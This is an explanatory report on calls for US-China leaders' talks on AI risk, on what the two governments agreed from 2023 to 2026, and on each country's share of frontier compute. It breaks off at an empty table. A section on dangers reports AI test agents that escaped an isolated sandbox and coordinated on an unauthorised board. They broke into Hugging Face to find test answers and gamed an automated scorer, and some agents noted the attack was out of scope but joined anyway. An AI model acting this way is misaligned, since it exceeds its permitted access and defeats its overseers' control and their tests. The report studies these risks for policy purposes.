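# US-China Talks on AI Risks: The Case for a Leaders' Summit and Its Precedents

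## What is proposed, and what dangers would it address?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, some former officials, scholars and politicians in both countries have argued that the two presidents should deal directly with each other on the dangers of these models, roughly as American and Soviet leaders came to do on nuclear weapons. This has partly happened, as AI came up when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They are expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

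The best-known statement of the proposal is *The Path to AI Arms Control*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay by former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. The essay proposed that Joe Biden and Xi discuss AI privately and face to face, perhaps straight after the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in San Francisco that November. Each president would tell the other how he personally judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. They would then set up an advisory group, mostly of American and Chinese AI scientists, to inform the next round. This opening step would not limit anyone's AI. Formal negotiations among all the countries with advanced AI programmes and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency would come later.

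Kissinger and Allison limited their proposal to the United States and China because they thought no other country had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. They believed this gave Washington and Beijing a "narrow window of opportunity". Their reasoning drew on nuclear history. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies in nearly everything, but both stood to lose if nuclear weapons spread to other states or to terrorists, so they worked together to prevent this while they went on competing. The same history made Kissinger and Allison sceptical of bolder schemes, such as a pause in AI development. They claim that no great power has ever forgone a technology that a rival might use against it, as a pause would require a leading state to do.

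Kissinger and Allison acknowledge that AI differs from nuclear weapons in important ways. Private companies drive its development, whereas governments built the bomb. Its deployment is also harder to observe than warheads, which can be counted, and it moves too fast for negotiations that take decades. Each difference is a reason to doubt that an agreement would work, and Kissinger had expressed such a doubt himself. MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019) quotes him telling an audience at MIT that with AI, "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons". The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* raises a more political objection, that Washington can hardly expect Beijing's help in stopping the spread of dangerous AI while it enforces export controls that target China. Both doubts apply to what Kissinger and Allison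 hoped would follow from a private conversation, but not to the conversation itself, which needs no inspectors or shared secrets.

Others have since made similar calls. In January 2026, Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, argued in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that neither country can safely race ahead without engaging the other on the risks. Before the Beijing meeting, MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) listed the columnist Thomas Friedman, the author Sebastian Mallaby and the former diplomat David Meale as fellow supporters. It asked only that the presidents start a dialogue and leave its content to technical experts in government. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an op-ed in the conservative Washington Examiner, went further and called for a treaty. In April, Senator Bernie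 Sanders brought American and Chinese scientists to the Capitol to argue for cooperation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked him for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Within weeks, Bessent named planned talks on "AI protocols" as one of the Beijing summit's three main achievements.

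That last detail comes from AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), which also collects Chinese views on the debate. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to resume at the Davos forum in January, and in Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established think tank, came closest to Kissinger and Allison's position, arguing that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries towards effective rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University disagrees, arguing that governance by a closed club of technological powers is unacceptable and that poorer countries must have a place in it.

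### The case in six premises

Advocates differ in what they want from a summit, but the case for one rests on roughly the same six claims.

1. The gravest dangers of frontier AI cross borders, so neither country can protect itself by governing its own companies alone.
2. The United States and China hold most of frontier AI, so an agreement between them would cover most of the danger.
3. This will not last. There is a window, and it will close as other countries and groups catch up.
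4. Both countries would gain from an agreement.
5. Presidents can commit their states where officials cannot.
6. The promises would hold.

Kissinger and Allison draw largely on the nuclear record to argue for the claims about borders, the two countries, the window and mutual gain. They more or less take for granted that presidents should do the talking. Their essay contains evidence against the claim that promises would hold, since they say that nuclear constraints emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing.

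The case for talks depends on the dangers crossing borders. The urgency comes from a further claim, that the United States and China hold most of frontier AI now but soon will not. The faster others catch up, the more urgent a two-country agreement becomes, but the less it will cover a few years later. Unless Washington and Beijing also agree to slow the spread, their shrinking lead is as good an argument for a wider negotiation as for a quick bilateral one.

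The United States, China and 27 others signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which calls many AI risks "inherently international in nature". Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from both countries and found experts in each who feared AI systems that escape human control. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that the fear exists on both sides but not how common it is.

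### Four dangers

An AI system may act outside its developers' control. The clearest case so far occurred in July 2026 and involved AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran the test in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet, without the filters that normally block high-risk cyber work. The agents found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI (2026), they were looking for the solutions to the test.

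TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* describes a later review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Some 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had tried to keep apart, exchanged about 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had set some impossible tasks, and the agents had turned to tricking the automated scorer. Many wrote in their messages that attacking Hugging Face was outside the test but joined in anyway, according to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*.

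The conditions were unusual and the damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions no tampering with the platform's public models. Still, the agents got past containment that a leading company had designed for them, and no human had directed them to. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", though this is an expert's impression, not a measurement. Another finding may matter more. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), which also reports Cotra's remark, the investigators had too much data to read by hand and relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack to read it. They were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

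Newsbeast mentions similar incidents with models from the American company Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal, so the problem has crossed a border at least once. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because the commercial models it tried first had blocked the material as dangerous. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), who works on security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says this highlights the importance of international cooperation. But GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines and didn't need the agreement of any Chinese company or official, so the episode is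 better evidence for the usefulness of open models than for that of talks.

The two governments sound most alike on the danger of misuse by non-state groups. Both worry about terrorists and criminal gangs, as the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) notes. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 have found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expects Chinese models to catch up soon. Bessent has warned of AI-driven attacks on American banks. A risk evaluation that MacCarthy and Schonander cite found that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Refusal rates don't measure whether a terrorist could build such a weapon, but the gap shows why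 one country's rules are not enough, since a user whom an American model refuses can try a Chinese one.

Automated decisions could also cause military escalation. In Xiao's account, an automated system issues a false warning, misclassifies a target or carries out a cyber operation that nobody intended. The other side takes this for a deliberate attack and, with little time and little trust, retaliates. Any example has to be partly hypothetical, but one can be built from a real incident. When Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in, it did not know which model was behind it, and OpenAI publicly identified its own models five days later. If agents from an American company had instead entered a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan, a five-day delay in identifying them could have been long enough for China to retaliate. Biden and Xi addressed the most extreme version of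 this danger in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The last danger is competitive pressure to cut safety work, which makes the other three worse. Testing and containment take time, so a developer that skips them gains on one that does not. OpenAI acknowledged this after the July break-in, when it tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity". It had just caused a public incident, and a company or government that fears losing a race may not accept the same delay. Kissinger and Allison worried chiefly about rivalry among firms, but the clearest recent example comes from President Trump. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) criticises his statement in July that "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." In September he refused to slow AI development, on the ground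 that the United States was ahead of China (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

This is also the danger that a government can do least about alone, since it fears being the only one to slow down. Yet it seems to have been missing from the presidents' agenda. The Wire China cites American press reports, which neither government has confirmed, that the topics for Beijing were unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors.

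### Summits, talks and treaties

A leaders' summit is a meeting of heads of state or government, in this case the US and Chinese presidents. It may last an hour, as the one in Shenzhen did, and much depends on what happens between summits. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) judged the May meeting by whether later meetings would confirm and extend what it began.

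Track 1 talks are official talks between governments. Track 2 talks are unofficial and bring together experts who have no authority to make commitments, while track 1.5 talks include both officials and experts. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held a track 2 dialogue on AI since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). *Ahead of Beijing*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an American group's trip to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control over AI. Such talks are inexpensive and fairly candid, but no one has to act on them.

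A confidence-building measure reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons or technology. Hotlines and advance notifications are the usual examples, and the emergency contact points that Xiao proposes for AI would be another. Arms control goes further by setting agreed limits on the possession, testing, deployment or use of weapons. Kissinger and Allison use the phrase loosely to include tacit restraint and informal understandings, such as the one under which Washington and Moscow did not interfere with each other's surveillance. That is why they could call a private conversation a step towards "AI arms control". Arms control in the stricter sense is much harder for AI because the technology has so many civilian uses, and CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) describes a ban on all its military applications as probably infeasible.

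A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. It can cover any subject, and states can also agree to limit weapons without one. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a direct line for AI incidents and to hold government talks, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general, while researchers usually use it for an AI that outperforms humans at everything. The direct line is a confidence-building measure, close to what Xiao had asked for three weeks earlier but far from the treaty proposed in the Washington Examiner op-ed.

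## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI since 2023?

AI has come up at six meetings between American and Chinese presidents since November 2023. Under Biden, these led to one round of official talks and a sentence on nuclear weapons that both governments put in writing. Under Trump, they have led to promises of regular talks and a direct line for incidents. As far as is publicly known, the presidents have signed nothing on AI. Each government publishes its own account of what the leaders agreed, and the accounts of the two most recent meetings differ.

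### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California, in the week of the APEC summit in San Francisco. This was the occasion that Kissinger and Allison had suggested. The presidents agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of AI, but they set no date or agenda. The agreement took up about a line in each government's summary of the long meeting, which also covered Taiwan, fentanyl and military contacts. Researchers at Fudan University trace the later official talks back to this meeting.

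The talks took place six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one, which also included officials responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet. The two governments issued separate summaries rather than a joint statement, and both called the discussion constructive. The Americans also said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry.

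The two governments never held a second round, which Fudan's researchers say had been planned but did not go ahead after Trump returned to the White House. His return can't be the whole explanation, because he was inaugurated eight months after the Geneva talks. The complaints in Geneva suggest another reason. Washington wanted to discuss risks but not its controls on chip exports, while Beijing seems to have regarded the controls as part of the subject. Since the two governments had set no timetable at Woodside, either could let the talks lapse without openly breaking a promise.

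The two governments cooperated at the United Nations in 2024, when each co-sponsored the other's non-binding General Assembly resolution on AI. On 16 November 2024, at the APEC summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called in general terms for prudence in developing military AI.

The Lima statement covers only one decision, and neither government is known to have changed anything because of it. It provided for no further talks or verification, and Biden left office two months later. But the American and Chinese summaries of the meeting both included the commitment in nearly the same words, so China's acceptance is on record in its own government's document. Nothing that Trump and Xi are said to have agreed about military AI has been documented this way so far.

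### Trump's return and the Beijing summit

For most of 2025 the official talks on AI were dormant. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, their first meeting of Trump's second term. According to Fudan, AI was listed among the areas with good prospects for cooperation, and both sides said they wanted to develop it. This did not revive the Geneva talks, and the two governments returned seriously to the subject only when they were preparing for Trump's state visit to Beijing of 13–15 May 2026.

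Diplomats and technology officials ran the Geneva round, but in 2026 the two governments coordinated AI mainly through their trade negotiators, with Bessent expected to lead for the United States. Fudan explains that the trade teams were already meeting often and had a channel that worked. It also expected the change to shift the talks towards trade matters such as export controls, on which the two sides had disagreed in Geneva.

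Judgements of what the Beijing summit achieved on AI vary. Bessent counted planned talks on "AI protocols" among its main results. The summary of outcomes in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, covers beef, 200 Boeing planes, Iran and Taiwan but does not mention AI. In *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026), CSIS analysts say the meeting revealed how little progress the two countries had made on AI, cyber operations and export controls. Fudan University (2026) was more positive and credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

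These views can be reconciled because the Beijing summit produced only an intention to talk, though even that has some value after two years without a round of talks. Before the summit, Fudan had also asked whether Trump and Xi would uphold or extend the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. The published outcomes that CSIS describes include neither.

Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an official AI dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear of losing the AI race, noting that China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. That explanation may give Beijing too much credit, because the Trump administration had announced its interest in May, well before those partnerships, and the Hugging Face break-in gave both governments a more immediate reason to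 talk.

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who headed the Chinese delegation, for the preparatory talks in New York on 20 September. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described the meeting as trade talks and mentioned AI only in its last sentence, from which China Daily took the headline *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent gave AI more weight, saying the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including cyberattacks by non-state groups and AI agents that escape control, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

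Trump and Xi held their main talks at the White House on 24 September. The next day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. Late that night, the White House published its results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on 26 September, and no joint text is publicly known.

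The two governments nonetheless announced much the same plans. They would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. This goes further than what they agreed at Woodside because it adds a deadline and the incident channel. Both referred to the "next" round, which implies that they counted an earlier one, presumably the talks in New York.

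Still, a fact sheet is a weak way to record a promise, because it is one government's summary of a visit, and that government can quietly leave an item out of the next one. The American list, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), also covers drug precursors, tariff cuts, annual purchases of ten million tonnes of coal, and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. Nothing suggests that the AI items have a different legal standing from the others.

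According to Arab48, the White House fact sheet also names neither an agency to run the channel nor a type of incident that would require its use. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody knew what notifications each side would give the other. It is therefore unclear whether an event like the Hugging Face break-in would require Washington to notify Beijing.

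In a speech at a National Committee on US-China Relations dinner in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture at the same dinner, but only Bessent described plans for model testing, according to the broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026). The exchange of test methods is so far only an American expectation, but it would be the most technical thing the two governments have done together on AI.

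### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of APEC and before a three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin. Three days earlier, Washington had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026), Xinhua reported on the day of the meeting that the two sides had agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship and that Xi had called for closer coordination on AI safety.

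The American account came from interviews and remarks to reporters. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he ranked this among the trip's major achievements. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* that Trump spoke the same day of "joint guardrails".

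The table compares the two governments' accounts of Washington and Shenzhen. For Washington, the American wording comes from AFP's report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Mint and from the Foreign Ministry's summary of the talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). For Shenzhen, Global Times (2026) carries Xinhua's account.

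| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington: talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, next exchange by November | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits, next round in November |
| Washington: incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Washington: name | The leaders agreed to say SI instead of AI | China "respects the US side's wording" |
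| Washington: regulation | Trump wants to leave SI "exactly where it is" and says China does too | The two sides can jointly prevent misuse, and AI must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen: safety | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | More communication and coordination against safety risks, with AI always under human control |
| Shenzhen: military use | Humans take part in military decisions, and SI is not autonomous in major military actions | Xinhua's account, as reported, does not mention military decisions |

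The disagreement over the name is minor, but it shows how an American claim of agreement can go beyond the evidence. After the talks, Trump wrote only that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. The White House then described this in its fact sheet as an agreement between the two leaders. When asked, the Chinese ministry neither confirmed nor denied the agreement and said it respected the American choice of words, but China has continued to use "AI".

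The name "SI" could matter in practice if the two governments define it differently. Yeni Şafak's *US and China reach $30B tariff consensus* reports that SI is to replace AI for "applicable technologies", a phrase that doesn't specify which technologies are covered. After Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi had not gone into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). An official would need a definition to decide whether to use the incident channel. China's "AI-related incidents" could include the failure of a fairly simple system, which an American official might not regard as SI.

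On regulation, the American account has changed more than the Chinese one. Before the September summit, Trump wanted to leave AI alone and said China did too. By November he told Fox News that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Xi spoke in both months of keeping AI under human control, but the published Chinese accounts included no agreement on joint regulation. Trump may have moved towards Xi's position, but his remark to Fox is weak evidence of a policy. At about the same time, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he declared his opposition to "anything to control or stifle" the technology.

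The military promise is the most significant item in the table and the least supported. Bessent gave three versions of it in one interview. The broadest was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a drone's choice of target. He also said that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and then that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. A general who orders an offensive would satisfy the last version even if his drones then chose every target. The Lima statement was clearer because it specified which decision humans must control.

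The difference affects military programmes. On 30 September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. It could easily comply with Bessent's narrowest version, but the broadest might prevent much of its intended work. China has a similar interest. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Humans might then control very few decisions despite being involved in all of them.

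The public record doesn't settle whether Xi agreed to this. His published call for human control over AI is consistent with Bessent's account, but he had said the same in September, when nobody claimed a military agreement. Xi may have accepted a specific promise that Beijing prefers not to publish, or he may have repeated his general principle, which Bessent then described in military terms. The lack of an American text is another reason for caution. VOA reports that the promise appeared in no written statement released after the talks, and the White House did not reply when The Epoch Times, which first published Frudd's report, asked for further comment. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the promise would work or be monitored.

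### What has happened since

The November deadline for the next round of the SI Dialogue has passed. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. As of 4 December, there is no known public record of a separate round or of who led it. The round may still have taken place, since officials could have met quietly or announced a meeting only in Chinese.

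The governments may also count Shenzhen as the November round. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting there would advance the dialogue, and a day after his speech Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported him as saying that the two countries had already launched it. But a short meeting of presidents that also dealt with trade and Taiwan would be a poor substitute for the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had described, and the governments would have met their deadline without yet doing the work planned for the dialogue.

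There is also no sign that the incident channel is in use. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it. A week later, EconoTimes reported that no public statement had explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. So far the evidence supports only a promise to create the channel, though officials could be building it out of public view, and such a channel might work for months before anyone outside government heard of it.

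The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In September the two governments announced that Trump and Xi each intended to attend the summit the other was hosting. On 22 November CNN still expected them to meet in Miami, in a report reposted by HeadTopics as *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. Washington seems keen on the meeting. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that it had removed much of the substance from the summit's own agenda and that sources saw the event as a setting for the two presidents to meet. No AI agenda for the meeting is publicly known.

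Time may be short for reasons largely unrelated to AI. The Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and take over in January, and CNN notes that they too want tighter controls on technology exports. Han Lin of The Asia Group, a consulting firm, called the G20 the "last chance" for American companies that want something from Beijing. It may also be the last chance for the AI promises, which depend heavily on the two presidents' personal relationship and on Bessent's contacts with the Chinese trade team.

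| Status on 4 December 2026 | Item | Evidence and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | Meetings between Trump and Xi at which they discuss AI | Both governments report discussions of AI in Washington and Shenzhen |
| Operating | Contact on AI between the trade teams | China Daily and Bessent both report the New York talks of 20 September, but no later session on AI is publicly known |
| Promised by both governments | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both published the commitment in 2024, under Biden, without a way of checking it |
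| Promised by both governments | A further round of the SI Dialogue by November | No public record of a separate round |
| Promised by both governments | The incident channel | No known operator, threshold or procedure, and no sign that it works yet |
| Reported by one side only | Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent's account; VOA found no written statement of it |
| Reported by one side only | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | Trump's remarks, without details |
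| Reported by one side only | Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent's stated expectation |
| Reported by one side only | Agreement to say "super intelligence" | The White House's account, which China has not confirmed |

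## Do only two countries hold frontier AI, and for how long?

The case for a leaders' summit rests on the claim that the United States and China dominate frontier AI, but only for a limited time. The figures support the claim of dominance well, but only partly support the claim that it is temporary. Other countries are not catching up quickly, though open-weight models make many new capabilities available to anyone within months.

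### What the two countries hold

The United States has most of the world's compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks the industry, based this October 2026 estimate on customs records.

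The better-known figures, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled a dataset of 500 systems. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that the UN's scientific panel on AI repeated these figures in July 2026. The newer estimate tracks chips rather than known supercomputers, so its lower share for China doesn't mean that China has lost ground. In both estimates, the rest of the world has less than a fifth. Germany, Japan and France once led in high-performance computing, but Epoch AI describes their role in AI clusters as marginal.

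Chinese compute is hard to count. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the figures for Chinese clusters as a minimum, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, which American rules generally allow and Epoch AI leaves out of its smuggling estimate. Even so, Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to get much closer to the American cloud companies (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*).

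Counts of data centres are less useful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the United States 5,427 and China 449, fewer than Germany or Britain, but a small server hall and a giant campus each count as one. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger would have roughly matched the world's largest data centre as of August 2024, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders.

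Model releases are less lopsided. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable American models released in 2025, 30 Chinese and five South Korean, with one each from Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong. The list extends beyond the frontier because it includes influential and much-cited models as well as the most capable ones. The United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute of the models in the same database, according to a tally by the writer Dror Poleg.

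### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. By this measure, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The newest models in the comparison date from December 2025.

Later measurements disagree about whether the gap is widening. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government agency, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older, and concluded that China was falling further behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests the agency may have a political agenda and cites independent measurements in which the gap stays roughly constant. Stanford's index, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity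 in AI model performance* (2026), puts the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. That is compatible with a lag of several months, since a small difference in test scores can take a long time to make up.

In July 2026 the gap seemed almost to vanish. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and published results on 35 tests. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's newsletter article *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A developer can choose tests that suit its model, but the independent firm Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 third in the world, behind those two models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that China could close the gap quickly, but warned that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 might widen it again somewhat.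 Both have since come out, so K3's ranking is better evidence of how fast China can catch up than of where it stands in December.

All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. If a company has a stronger model that it has not released, the gap between public models could be smaller or larger than the real gap.

### How capabilities spread

Once a company publishes a model's weights, neither government can recall the copies. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and counted back to the last date when the world's leading model was not significantly better.

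Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April and scored 151.6 on the index. The first closed model in Epoch's table to beat that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. Epoch's average is shorter partly because its test for catching up is lenient. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average rose to six months.

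The true lag may be longer still. Epoch notes that open models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that closed companies don't always release their best work. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch's four-month lag roughly eight months. But according to the same post, private testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and their results may exaggerate the gap if the hosted versions perform worse than the originals.

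Cyber skills matter more for misuse than an average over many tests, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in those skills at six to seven months. Epoch based this October 2026 estimate on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its cyber index. Epoch also gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. A fix reveals the flaw it repairs, and the model turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who can do this can target users before they receive the update.

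The best open-weight models in Epoch's data are Chinese. Their spread depends on release decisions by a handful of Chinese companies, so Beijing could slow it, whether alone or as part of an agreement. Nothing the two governments have announced would require this.

A capability also spreads as it takes less hardware to run. K3 can be downloaded, but even at half a byte per parameter it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. In 2025, however, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less. Better training data helps to explain how small models improve. Stanford HAI cites Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an American model that has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several tests. A capability may therefore reach organisations with their own servers within months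 and a determined individual within about a year.

New developers in other countries have made much less difference. The French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. It scored 134.9 on Epoch's index, about level with an Anthropic model from the previous October. South Korea's LG AI Research produced four notable models in 2025, as many as DeepSeek, but that count doesn't measure capability. State money doesn't guarantee a place at the frontier either. In May 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory in the United Arab Emirates, released Falcon-40B, which scored 104. GPT-4, released two months earlier, scored 126.

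These examples are old, and a newer entrant may have done better. But any challenger needs compute, and the forecasts don't show the rest of the world gaining much. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 China will have about 15% of the world's compute, Europe 5% and all other countries outside the United States 11%. The United States and China would still hold about 84%. If that is even roughly right, the two countries' lead would last longer than Kissinger and Allison's "narrow window" suggests, though the phrase does fit the time they have to contain a particular capability.

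### One diplomatic step in four months

This lag could be shorter than the time between leaders' meetings. Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September 2026, 132 days after their Beijing summit ended on 15 May. If a closed model had acquired a dangerous ability on the last day of the Beijing summit, and an open model had matched it exactly four months later, anyone could have downloaded a model with that ability nine days before the presidents met again.

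| Assumed lag | When the ability becomes downloadable | What the two governments have done by then |
|---|---|---|
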